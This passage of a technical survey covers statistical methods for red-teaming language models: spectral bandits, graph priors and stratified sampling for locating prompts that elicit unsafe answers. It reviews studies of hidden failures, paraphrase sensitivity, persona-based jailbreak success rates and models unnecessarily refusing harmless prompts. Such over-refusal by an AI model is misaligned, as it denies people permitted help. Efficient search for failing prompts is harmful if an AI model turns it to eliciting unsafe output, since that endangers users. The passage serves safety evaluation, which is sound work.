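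The second sum is the smoothness penalty, so the estimates f̂ are the same as those from the Gaussian smoothness prior with m = 0 and σ² = s². Each prompt also gets a width

w_i = √( [ (L + εI + M)^(−1) ]_ii ),

where M holds the probe counts. This is the posterior standard deviation divided by σ.

SpectralUCB (for "upper confidence bound") probes the prompt with the highest value of f̂_i + c w_i. A prompt can therefore win because its estimated rate is high or because the estimate is uncertain. The multiplier is

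c = R √( 2d log(1 + T/(Kε)) + 8 log(1/δ) ) + C.

T is the total number of probes, K is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. R is an upper bound on the noise, C is an upper bound on the roughness of the failure rates, and d is the effective dimension.

*Spectral Thompson Sampling* (Kocák, Valko and colleagues, 2014) replaces the upper bound with a random draw. Its algorithm, SpectralTS, samples failure rates for all prompts together from a Gaussian centred on f̂ with covariance v²(L + εI + M)^(−1), where v controls how widely the draws vary. It then probes the prompt with the highest sampled rate. Each step takes on the order of N² operations, compared with N³ for SpectralUCB. However, Kocák, Munos and colleagues later found that SpectralUCB could be just as fast if it updated the upper bounds only when necessary.

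A third algorithm, SpectralEliminator, works in phases, each twice as long as the last. During a phase, it probes the remaining prompt with the largest width. At the end of the phase, it drops every prompt whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit.

The upper-confidence and Thompson rules work with any Gaussian process, including one with a kernel on the embeddings. The team uses the posterior mean and covariance from that process instead.

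### The effective dimension

The effective dimension measures how many patterns a budget of T probes can usefully distinguish. Kocák and colleagues define it as

d = the maximum of [ sum over i of log(1 + t_i/λ_i) ] / log(1 + T/(Kε)), rounded up,

where the maximum is over all ways of dividing T into non-negative amounts t_1 to t_N. The best division works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. It fills the smallest λ_i first and brings every pattern it reaches up to the same level.

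For the chain of four prompts with ε = 0.1, the λ_i are 0.1, 0.69, 2.1 and 3.51. If T = 10, the water level is (6.4 + 10)/4 = 4.1 and the four amounts are 4.0, 3.41, 2.0 and 0.59. The logarithms are 3.71, 1.79, 0.67 and 0.15, which sum to 6.33. Dividing by log(101) = 4.62 gives 1.37, which rounds up to d = 2. With 1,000 probes, d would be 3.

Valko and colleagues originally defined the effective dimension as the largest d for which (d − 1)λ_d is at most T/log(1 + T/ε). This definition also gives 2 for the chain with ten probes, but the old bounds depended on 2d, so the comparable figure is 4.

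The saving is larger in a pool with many similar prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts form 20 separate groups of 50, with an edge of weight one between every pair in a group. L then has 20 eigenvalues of zero and 980 eigenvalues of 50. With ε = 0.1 and 300 probes, the calculation of d assigns the whole budget to the 20 patterns with eigenvalue zero, and d is 20. With 10,000 probes, d is 34, still far below the number of prompts. In the Thompson sampling paper, a graph of 2,019 films had an effective dimension of 5 for 200 recommendations. In a sparse graph, though, all the eigenvalues are small, and d can be of order T.

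The effective dimension d depends on the graph, the budget and ε, but not on any test result, so a small d isn't evidence that failure rates are smooth. Multiplying all the edge weights by ten would tend to lower d, but it would also multiply the smoothness energy of the true failure rates by ten.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Cumulative regret is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. For a red team it would be

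T × (highest failure rate in the pool) − sum of the failure rates of the prompts it probed.

The guarantee for SpectralUCB requires four conditions:

- The graph is known in advance.
- The noise averages zero given the past, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. For failure/no-failure results, R = 1/2 is enough.
- Every expected payoff is between −1 and 1.
- C is at least √( f^T L f + ε × sum of f_i² ), where f holds the true failure rates.

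Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

[ 2R √( 2d log(1 + T/(Kε)) + 8 log(1/δ) ) + 2C + 2 ] × √( 2dT log(1 + T/(Kε)) ).

This bound grows like d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under the same conditions, the SpectralTS bound grows like d√(T log N). SpectralEliminator improves this to √(dT) when payoffs are between 0 and 1. Kocák and colleagues also show that for every d and T there is a problem on which no algorithm can do better than order √(dT).

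For a realistic test budget, the numerical value of the SpectralUCB bound is useless. In the pool with 20 groups, with 300 probes, R = 1/2, δ = 5% and, generously, C = 0, the bound exceeds 4,000, but 300 probes can't produce a regret above 300. The theory does show how the difficulty scales, because the bound grows with d, whereas the corresponding bound for a standard linear bandit algorithm grows with N.

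A red team also cannot directly know C. If C is too small, the true rates can lie outside the confidence limits, and the algorithm may give too few probes to prompts that fail often. The team can avoid choosing C in advance by letting it grow slowly with the number of probes, but the guarantee then holds only once C is large enough.

### The film experiments

Valko and colleagues report that a good estimator of a user's preferences for "thousands of items" can be learned from "just tens of node evaluations". Their evidence comes from two collections of film ratings, MovieLens and Flixster. Most users had rated only some of the films, so they filled in the gaps with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. The graph joined each film to the ten films with the most similar such lists. For MovieLens, they used one half of the data for the payoffs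 and the other half for the graph.

They then picked 50 users from each collection and made 100 recommendations to each user. They compared SpectralUCB with LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that penalises all the eigenvectors equally. On MovieLens the average regret was 43.5 for SpectralUCB and 133.1 for LinUCB. On Flixster, with 4,546 films, it was 37.6 and 99.9. Kocák, Munos and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller sets of 618 and 972 films, with 20 users for each set, and the spectral algorithms again did consistently better.

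This is good evidence that the graph helped, but the conditions were easier than those a red team would face. Film payoffs from a factorisation are probably smoother than raw ratings, and the graph came from the same kind of factorisation. The noise was also small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 in the 2020 experiments. A single probe of a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it would take 36 probes of that prompt to average the noise down to 0.05. The score was the regret of the recommendations, which can be low even if the estimates for most unrecommended films are poor.

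Another experiment in the 2020 paper shows how strongly regret depends on smoothness. The researchers generated a random graph of 500 nodes and built payoffs from its 5, 25 or 100 smoothest eigenvectors, or from all 500. The effective dimension was about 8 in every case. The table shows the regret after 100 choices.

| Eigenvectors in the payoffs | Smoothness energy | Regret of SpectralUCB | Regret of SpectralTS |
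|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 32.8 |
| 100 | 58.1 | 108.2 | 94.1 |
| 500 | 216.9 | 130.5 | 123.8 |

The graph, the budget and the effective dimension didn't change, yet SpectralUCB's regret rose more than fortyfold.

### Why regret is usually the wrong score

Cumulative regret suits a film service better than a red team. Every bad recommendation annoys a user, but a prompt that passes a safety test uses up only one probe and may teach the team something useful. A bandit can also achieve low regret without helping a red team. If its tenth probe finds a prompt that always fails, it can probe that prompt 290 more times and finish with at least 291 failures, nearly all from that prompt. A team that wants a list of distinct failures should at least forbid such repeats.

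Simple regret is a better score than cumulative regret for finding the worst prompt. It is the difference between the highest failure rate in the pool and the failure rate of the prompt that the team names at the end, so mistakes along the way don't count. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller an algorithm's upper bound on cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the simple regret is always at least exp(−a × cumulative regret) for some positive constant a. An algorithm that quickly settles on a good option doesn't test the alternatives enough to establish that none is better. Probing every option equally often is a good benchmark when the budget is large.

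### Finding the worst prompt

Thaker, Malu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing and Satisficing in Multi-armed Bandits with Graph Information*, use a graph to find the best option with few trials. Their algorithm, GRUB, gives each option an effective number of plays,

t_i = 1 / [ (M + ρL)^(−1) ]_ii,

where ρ sets the strength of the smoothness penalty. This is the number of direct probes that would give the same precision without a graph. If a team probes both ends of the four-prompt chain ten times and sets ρ = 5, the ends have 11.4 effective plays each. The two middle prompts have 5.3 each, although nobody has probed them.

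GRUB starts with one probe in each separate piece of the graph. It then keeps probing and eliminates prompts whose upper limits fall below the highest lower limit, sometimes without probing them. Without a graph, the number of probes needed grows with the sum of 1/Δ² over all the prompts, where Δ is a prompt's distance from the highest failure rate. With a graph, only the prompts that are hard to distinguish from the worst one need that many probes each. The rest need far fewer because a few probes can rule out a whole neighbourhood.

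The basic version of GRUB probes the remaining prompts in turn. In the experiments, it worked better to probe the remaining prompt with the largest V_ii, which is the one with the fewest effective plays. On graphs of 229 LastFM users and 242 GitHub users, this rule found the best option in about 300 rounds, compared with about 4,500 for a method that ignored the graph. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers invented the payoffs to be smooth on the graph. The fifteenfold saving therefore shows how much a correct smoothness assumption can help, but not whether the assumption holds for language models.

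GRUB's proven confidence limits are also very wide. With 1,000 prompts, 100 effective plays, R = 1/2 and δ = 5%, they extend at least 1.66 either side of the estimate, although failure rates range from 0 to 1. A team would have to use narrower limits and give up the guarantee. Kocák and colleagues similarly say that a smaller multiplier often works better in practice for spectral bandits, but that some bounds may no longer hold.

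Smoothness makes the worst prompt hard to identify, because its neighbours should fail almost as often. Separating a failure rate of 50% from one of 48% takes about 25 times as many probes as separating 50% from 40%. Thaker and colleagues therefore offer a version that accepts any option within a chosen margin of the best, which would probably satisfy most red teams.

### Finding every prompt above a threshold

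A team may instead want every prompt with a failure rate above some limit τ. A natural rule is to probe the prompt with the smallest value of

|f̂_i − τ| / √V_ii,

the distance from the threshold in standard deviations. With a threshold of 5%, a prompt estimated at 6% with a standard deviation of 2 points scores 0.5. One estimated at 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points scores 2.5. This rule probes the 6% prompt, while an upper-confidence rule would choose the 30% prompt, which is already very likely to be above the limit.

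*Thresholding Graph Bandits with GrAPL* (2019) develops an algorithm for this goal and relates its error rate to the number of probes, the graph and the smoothness of the payoffs. In tests on synthetic data and a network of political blogs, using the graph substantially reduced classification errors.

Another approach is to look for the boundary between prompts above and below the threshold. *S2* (Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu, 2015) does this for graphs where every node has one of two labels. The algorithm labels random nodes until it has found both kinds. It then finds the shortest path that connects any pair of nodes with opposite labels, and labels the node at its midpoint. Repeating this soon finds an edge whose ends have different labels. The algorithm removes that edge and moves on to the next shortest path, which is often close by, so it can follow the boundary through the graph. When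 no such paths remain, it goes back to labeling random nodes.

The number of labels S2 needs depends mainly on how many nodes touch the boundary. On a 32-by-32 grid with different labels on the left and right halves, 64 of the 1,024 nodes touch it, and the paper's bound is about 205 labels for a 95% chance of finding the whole boundary. In an experiment with 400 images of handwritten 1s and 2s, 92 images touched the boundary, and S2 needed 96 labels on average to find them all. For 4s and 9s, which look more alike, 290 of the 400 images touched the boundary and S2 needed 291 labels, so no method could have saved many labels there.

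These figures assume that one probe reveals the true label. If each probe gives the wrong label 10% of the time, the simplest remedy is to repeat the probe and take a majority vote. By the paper's bound, that means 32 probes per label on the grid, or about 6,600 in total. If probes are wrong 40% of the time, it means almost 500 per label. Probes have that error rate when a prompt fails 40% of the time and the label records whether it fails more than half the time.

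Small groups also take many probes to find, since S2 can't trace a boundary until it has found a node on each side. If only five connected prompts out of 1,024 are above the threshold, the bound is about 1,700 random labels, more than the whole pool.

### How many probes does a map need?

Puy, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Random sampling of bandlimited signals on graphs*, give a direct answer for functions that consist entirely of the k smoothest patterns. They call these functions k-bandlimited. Recovering one takes at least k measurements, because there are k unknown weights. The researchers prove that random sampling is sufficient with

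(3/η²) × k × log(2k/δ)

measurements, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample and η, between 0 and 1, limits how much the sample can distort the size of the function. The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula.

To achieve this, the team must pick each prompt with probability equal to the sum of its squared values in the first k patterns, divided by k. If the pool consists of k separate groups, every group is equally likely to supply the next prompt, whatever its size. Uniform sampling could easily miss a small group. A team that uses these probabilities has to reweight its results before estimating the average failure rate.

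For 20 patterns, η = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,600 measurements, which is very cautious. If the patterns are 20 separate groups, about 117 random draws have a 95% chance of reaching all of them, and a team that picks one prompt from each group needs only 20.

With real probes, noise is a bigger problem than coverage. Estimating k weights from n well-spread probes leaves an average squared error of about kσ²/n per prompt. For 20 groups and σ² = 0.07, reaching a typical error of 5 percentage points takes 560 probes, or 28 per group, and reaching 2 points takes 3,500. Without the graph, a pool of 1,000 prompts would need 28,000 probes to reach 5 points and 175,000 to reach 2.

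The savings depend on 20 patterns being enough. If the true failure rates within the groups vary by 5 points, a 5-point error remains even with unlimited probes. Allowing 100 patterns could capture more of the variation, but reducing the noise to 5 points would then take 2,800 probes instead of 560.

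## Do similar prompts fail at similar rates?

Similar prompts do fail at similar rates to some extent. The best direct evidence comes from Broadwater and Broadwater, who tested whether failures among a prompt's neighbours predict its own. Studies of paraphrases seem to show the opposite, because models often refuse one wording of a request and answer another. But some of these studies collected only one response per wording, so the differences they found could be due to chance rather than different failure rates.

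### Hidden failures on AIR-Bench

Broadwater and Broadwater ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, at a temperature of 0.2. They probed each prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. They counted harmful answers and inadequate refusals as failures, but not pure gibberish.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 probes per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
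| Average failure rate, 150 probes per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 probes | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 probes | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 probes | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The failures are concentrated in a minority of prompts. If Qwen had failed on every prompt 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in five probes, and practically all of them in 150. So the failure rates vary a lot, and a graph has something to explain. (Gemma's 0.63% is far below the 19.5% that Broadwater measured on 90 AIR-Bench prompts with a similar definition of failure. The figures are more useful for comparing prompts within one study than for judging the model.)

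The study's main question was which prompts would fail in the deep run after passing all five probes. One simple rule scores each prompt by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that failed at least once in the five-probe run. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 intents of about 18 prompts each, which Broadwater and Broadwater divided into five folds. They scored each prompt using only results from the other four folds, so none of its neighbours shared its intent.

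They then looked at the 10% of prompts with the highest scores. For Qwen, 183 of these 493 prompts (37%) were hidden failures, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed, a lift of 2.31. For Gemma, 39 of 561 (7.0%) were hidden failures, compared with 3.8%, a lift of 1.82.

This is evidence of smoothness at a moderate distance, between requests with different intents. A red team would normally also have results for prompts with the same intent. Those should be more informative, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

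The relationship is also loose. Even in Qwen's top 10%, 63% of the prompts passed all 150 deep probes, so their failure rates are probably below 2%. All of them had already passed five probes, which removes most prompts that fail often. The top 10% contained only 23% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18% of Gemma's.

### What the other rankings add

Broadwater and Broadwater compared this rule with many others. For several of these, they trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on the five-probe results, using different descriptions of the prompts. The table shows the lift in the top 10%.

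| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failing prompts among 20 nearest neighbours | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Mean similarity to the 5 closest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| XGBoost, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| XGBoost, text features only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, benchmark labels only | 1.25 | 1.50 |
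| XGBoost, graph topology only | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| XGBoost, community features only | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The text features are 35 simple measurements, such as length, readability and the number of negations. The community features describe a prompt's cluster, including its size and how many different intents it contains.

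The best learned models did only slightly better than counting failing neighbours. They found 201 hidden failures for Qwen, compared with 183 by counting, and 44 for Gemma, compared with 39. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't test whether such differences were larger than chance would produce, and they treat the comparison of feature sets as exploratory. Picking the best of so many rankings after seeing the results also overstates how well it performs.

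Community features did worse than random selection on Gemma, but this isn't evidence against smoothness. They found 18 hidden failures where random selection would find about 21, give or take four, so the shortfall could easily be chance. More importantly, none of the graph features contain test results. They describe a prompt's position in the graph, such as how many neighbours it has or how tightly they cluster, so they could be useless even if neighbouring prompts had identical failure rates. The first two rows of the table test smoothness much more directly, because they use the neighbours' failures.

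Prompt length is a more serious worry. On Gemma, choosing the longest prompts found 35 hidden failures, almost as many as the neighbour rule did. If long prompts tend to have similar embeddings, some of the apparent smoothness on Gemma could come from length. That explanation doesn't work for Qwen, where both the longest and the shortest prompts had fewer hidden failures than average.

The evidence is also much stronger for Qwen than for Gemma. For XGBoost with embedding and text features, the 95% interval for the lift is 2.30 to 2.81 on Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 on Gemma. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty from refitting the model and treat prompts with the same intent as independent. The judge also agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses.

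A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, adds little. Broadwater and Broadwater probed Qwen five times with each of the benchmark's 313 prompts, then 20 more times, and ranked the prompts with XGBoost. They did this with and without a safety system prompt (standing instructions to the model to be safe), and scored failures in two ways.

| Condition and scoring | Hidden failures | Prompts selected | Hidden failures found | Lift |
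|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, binary safety | 2 | 31 | 1 | 4.98 |
| Safety prompt, StrongREJECT score | 8 | 31 | 2 | 2.46 |
| No safety prompt, binary safety | 21 | 28 | 3 | 1.41 |
| No safety prompt, StrongREJECT score | 16 | 28 | 2 | 1.25 |

The lift of 4.98 comes from a single prompt. All four lifts are above 1, but the confidence intervals include 1, which would mean no improvement. The four rows also aren't independent, because both scoring methods use the same responses.

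Broadwater and Broadwater say their results don't show that explicit graph structure is necessary, or that semantically similar prompts always have similar failure probabilities. That seems right. Counting failing neighbours relies on the same assumption as a smoothness prior, but they didn't fit a prior based on the graph Laplacian, and XGBoost did about as well using the embeddings without a graph.

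### Smooth rates can produce inconsistent answers

Paraphrases should be the easiest case for a smoothness prior, since they are about as similar as two different prompts can be. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of five paraphrases. Each set expressed one dual-use request, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, all five responses were safe in 53.24% of sets, all five were unsafe in 21.39%, and the remaining 25.37% had a mix of safe and unsafe responses. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that behaviour on dual-use requests is often sensitive to small changes of wording.

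Mixed results don't necessarily mean that the wording mattered, though. Suppose five paraphrases each fail 11.8% of the time, and we sample one response to each. The chance that all five responses are safe is 0.882^5, or about 53%. Nearly all of the remaining 47% of samples would contain both safe and unsafe responses, even though the five failure rates are identical. A smoothness prior is an assumption about the failure rates, and identical rates are as smooth as possible.

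A single rate of 11.8% can't explain all the results, because five unsafe responses in a row would then occur in only about 0.002% of sets. Failure rates must therefore differ between requests. But they needn't differ within a set. For example, the following pool would give exactly the reported percentages:

- On 52.4% of sets, the model never fails on any paraphrase.
- On 20.5%, it always fails on every paraphrase.
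- On 27.1%, it fails half the time on every paraphrase.

At the opposite extreme, every response is deterministic, so each paraphrase has a failure rate of either 0 or 1, and every mixed set contains paraphrases of both kinds. This may be close to the truth for the five of the 20 models that Uppaal and colleagues ran at temperature zero. They ran the other 15 through commercial services at the default temperature, so chance probably explains some of those models' mixed sets.

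Even if every response were deterministic, the result for one paraphrase would still help predict the results for the others. A mixed set has ten pairs of paraphrases, and four or six of those pairs disagree, depending on the split. Across all the sets, 10–15% of pairs would disagree. If all the models had the same average failure rate, two prompts from different sets would disagree 39–49% of the time. So paraphrases would agree much more often than unrelated requests, but a prior that treated paraphrases as interchangeable would be badly wrong about some of them.

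### Repeating each wording

Separating these explanations requires sending each wording to the model several times. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this, though it studies models that score a robot's progress on a task. The researchers repeated each query ten times for 300 combinations of a robot's movements and an instruction. Scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases, so chance explains very little of the variation there. Chance can matter more in creative writing tasks, where *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model.

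Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, applied a similar check to harmful requests. They wrote each of 370 requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They tested five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At temperature zero, 5–13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original form five times to two of the models, no additional request got an unsafe response, so for those two models the changes across forms reflect real differences in failure rates.

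But the same requests also tended to fail in several forms. GPT-4o-mini did worst in Chinese, where 13.5% of its responses were unsafe. If its failures in the other forms had all been on those same requests, 13.5% of requests would have failed in at least one form. If failures in different forms had been independent, 37% would have. The actual figure was 16.8%, much closer to complete overlap. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, complete overlap would give 14.9% and independence 42%, and the actual figure was 27.8%, about halfway between. These results are probably a bit too favourable to smoothness, because three of the four rewritten forms came from the same Chinese translation software and may share its quirks.

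*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) also tested each wording more than once and found that softening a request could turn consistent refusals into harmful answers.

*The Instability of Safety* found that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical responses, so researchers still need to run each prompt more than once. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12–58% of responses were identical when the researchers reran the same prompts, and 1.0–4.3% of verdicts changed.

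A stable average can hide changes in how often individual prompts fail. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on paraphrases of 262 prompts, with four responses to each paraphrase, and found no reliable change in how often the models made a particular kind of choice. But the rate could have risen for some prompts and fallen for others. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, averages changed little between most forms while individual requests switched between safe and unsafe.

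### Refusals of harmless requests

*When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan et al., 2025) measures how often models unnecessarily refuse similar prompts. Its ParaGuard dataset starts from 2,000 seed prompts, each with up to five rewrites that keep the intent. The prompts are harmless but often sound risky. The study tested nine models on 10,724 prompts at temperature zero and counted how many each model refused.

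Accepted and refused prompts sum to 10,724 for every model, and the refused share matches the published refusal rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Refusal rates range from 1.90% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

Anonto and colleagues argue that models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in consistency. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but their "confusion rates" were 40.88% and 0.40%. The confusion rate does not measure smoothness, so this gap does not show that the two models differ in smoothness.

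To compute it, the researchers take each refused prompt and find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They score how differently the model processes the refused prompt and each accepted one, using its token embeddings, its next-token probabilities and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text). A refusal counts as confused if the average score is at least 0.75. The calculation doesn't include how many of the other versions the model refused. The five accepted prompts can be versions of a different request, so refusals can count as confused even when the model consistently refuses every version. The threshold also exaggerates small differences, because the nine models' average scores all lie between 0.670 and 0.754.

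A direct measure would be the number of seeds with at least one refused version. With about 5.4 prompts per seed, Mistral's 499 refusals would affect about 450 seeds if they were scattered at random, but only about 93 if Mistral refused either all versions of a seed or none.

ParaGuard provides weak evidence that risky-sounding words affect refusals even when the meaning is similar. Among rewrites with a similar meaning and mostly different words, the model refused 9.8% of those that an automated classifier rated as riskier (18 of 183) and 6.4% of those it rated as safer (11 of 171). Both rates are based on few refusals.

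### Paraphrases of a persona

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used system prompts that each gave the model a personality with one dominant trait, such as openness or agreeableness. They wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and measured how often the same jailbreak (a text designed to get around the model's safety training) succeeded on the same 50 harmful requests.

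| Trait | Success with original wording | Mean over 10 paraphrases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 6.8 points |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 7.9 points |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 7.4 points |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 6.8 points |

The trait explains 73.5% of the variance in success rates among the 50 paraphrases, so prompts that describe the same personality have similar effects. However, for all five traits, the original wording has a lower success rate than the average of its paraphrases, by 12 points on average, so a team that tested only the paraphrases would have overestimated the original's success rate. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases and may have changed something in a consistent way, such as the tone.

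This result is also narrow because it comes from one attack on Llama-2-13B-chat, a 2023 model. Each success rate is an average over 50 requests, so the table doesn't show whether the same requests succeeded each time. In the same paper, a conscientious persona raised this attack's success rate on the smaller Llama-2-7B by 56 points but had no effect on another attack. Similar prompts may have similar failure rates under each attack, but failure rates estimated with one attack may be wrong for another.

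### How to measure smoothness

A team can check its own graph by comparing the squared difference in failure rates between neighbours with that between random pairs. The prior should help if neighbours differ much less than random pairs, but the graph is useless for predicting failures if they differ as much.

The observed shares of failures contain noise, which makes neighbours look more different than they are. If prompts i and j each get n probes, the expected squared difference between their observed shares is

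(p_i − p_j)² + p_i(1 − p_i)/n + p_j(1 − p_j)/n.

If two prompts both fail 20% of the time, their observed failure rates after five probes each would typically differ by about 25 percentage points. To correct for this, the team can estimate the sampling variance of each prompt's observed rate as y(1 − y)/(n − 1), where y is the observed rate and n is the number of probes, and subtract both estimates from the squared difference between the observed rates.

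For example, suppose the average squared difference is 0.05 between neighbours and 0.08 between random pairs, and noise accounts for 0.02 of each. The uncorrected ratio is 0.05/0.08, or 0.63. Subtracting the noise gives a corrected ratio of 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. A corrected ratio of 0 would mean that neighbours have identical failure rates, and a ratio of 1 would mean that they are no more alike than random pairs. If neighbours and random pairs have the same mean and variance, one minus the corrected ratio is the correlation between neighbours' failure rates.

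The correction needs at least two probes per prompt, because with one probe the noise estimate divides by zero. OpenSafeIntent has only one response per prompt, which isn't enough to compute a corrected ratio.

A permutation test shows whether the smoothness could be due to chance. The team keeps the graph fixed, shuffles the results among the prompts, and recalculates the average squared difference between neighbours. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled value is as low as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test works even with one probe per prompt. If some prompts got more probes than others, the team should shuffle only among prompts with the same number of probes.

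Shuffling within groups can also rule out simpler explanations. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this method to study which features of a judge's instructions affect how well different judge models agree. It shuffled the features 10,000 times per comparison, but only within blocks from the same experiment and prompt family. A red team could shuffle results among prompts of about the same length, which would address the worry about Gemma.

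A significant association still doesn't establish the cause. In that study, stricter instructions about output format were associated with better agreement, and the association easily passed the permutation test. But the effect fell by more than half and was no longer significant once the researchers held the other features fixed.

### Why a small test usually misses it

The squared difference (y_i − y_j)² equals y_i² + y_j² − 2y_i y_j. If every prompt has the same number of neighbours, shuffling the y values across prompts doesn't change the total of the squared terms, so only the products y_i y_j provide evidence of smoothness. A product is zero unless both neighbours failed at least once. When failures are rare, a small test may contain no such pair, and then it can't detect smoothness however good the graph is.

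In a hypothetical pool, a tenth of the prompts lie in regions where every prompt fails 10% of the time, and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 1%. Neighbours have identical rates. A team picks pairs of neighbours at random and counts the pairs in which both prompts fail at least once. The table shows the team's approximate chance of getting a significant result from a permutation test at the 5% level.

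| Total probes | Probes per prompt | Pairs | Chance that both fail in at least one pair | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 150 | 14% | 12% |
| 300 | 5 | 30 | 40% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1,500 | 78% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 300 | 99% | 94% |

With 300 probes, the team would most likely find no evidence of smoothness even if the pool were perfectly smooth. Although repeating each prompt doesn't help estimate the average, it helps detect smoothness because a prompt that fails 10% of the time usually passes a single probe.

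Broadwater and Broadwater could detect a relationship because their first run alone used 28,470 probes per model. A team with a few hundred probes usually can't confirm that its graph is useful before relying on it, so it has to get that evidence from earlier tests or other models.

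## How much does the prior help in estimating the average failure rate?

A smoothness prior helps less with the average failure rate than with a map. Random sampling is already unbiased for a pool of any size, so all a prior can do is reduce the variance. The variance of a single random probe has two sources:

p(1 − p) = (variance of the p_i between prompts) + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)).

Sorting the prompts into groups with similar failure rates can remove the variance between prompts. The remaining variance comes from the randomness of each probe's outcome. Better sorting can't reduce it, but the team can reduce it somewhat by choosing how many probes each group gets.

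### Stratified sampling

Suppose the team splits the pool into groups (strata), for example by clustering the similarity graph. Group h has a share W_h of the prompts and a failure rate p_h, and the team gives it n_h probes of randomly chosen prompts. The estimated average is the sum of W_h times the observed failure rate in group h. Its variance is

sum over h of W_h² σ_h² / n_h, where σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h).

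One more probe of group h reduces this variance by about W_h² σ_h² / n_h². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same in every group, because otherwise moving a probe from one group to another would lower the variance. So n_h should be proportional to W_h σ_h. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives a variance of (sum of W_h σ_h)² / n for n probes in total.

A simpler choice is proportional allocation, which gives each group probes in proportion to its size and so needs no guesses about failure rates. Its variance is the random-sampling variance minus the part that comes from differences between groups, so it essentially never does worse than random sampling.

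In the table, 90% of the prompts are in a safer group and 10% in a riskier one. The team has 300 probes, and the standard errors are in percentage points.

| Failure rates of the two groups | Random | Proportional | Neyman | Random probes that match 300 Neyman probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 52.5% | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 574 |
| 0.25% and 5.25% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 494 |
| 6.4% and 17.3% | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 312 |

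With failure rates of 2.5% and 52.5%, Neyman allocation gives 221 probes to the large group and 79 to the small one, which makes the budget worth nearly twice as many probes. With rates a tenth as high, grouping alone gains almost nothing, because nearly all the variance is coin-toss noise. The gain at these lower rates comes from sending a third of the probes to the small group, which has a tenth of the prompts.

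The last row is probably closer to what an embedding graph can do. Its riskier group fails 2.31 times as often as the pool, which matches the lift from counting failing neighbours to find hidden failures on Qwen. The comparison is rough because that lift is based on counts of prompts rather than failure rates, and a real graph would have more than two groups. If a graph separates safe from risky prompts only this well, 300 probes with the graph estimate the average failure rate as precisely as 312 without it.

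Neyman allocation also needs a guess at the failure rates before the test. If the team confuses the groups in the first row, it gives 290 probes to the large group and 10 to the small one. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 1.78 points, which is higher than with random sampling.

### Strata from a smaller model

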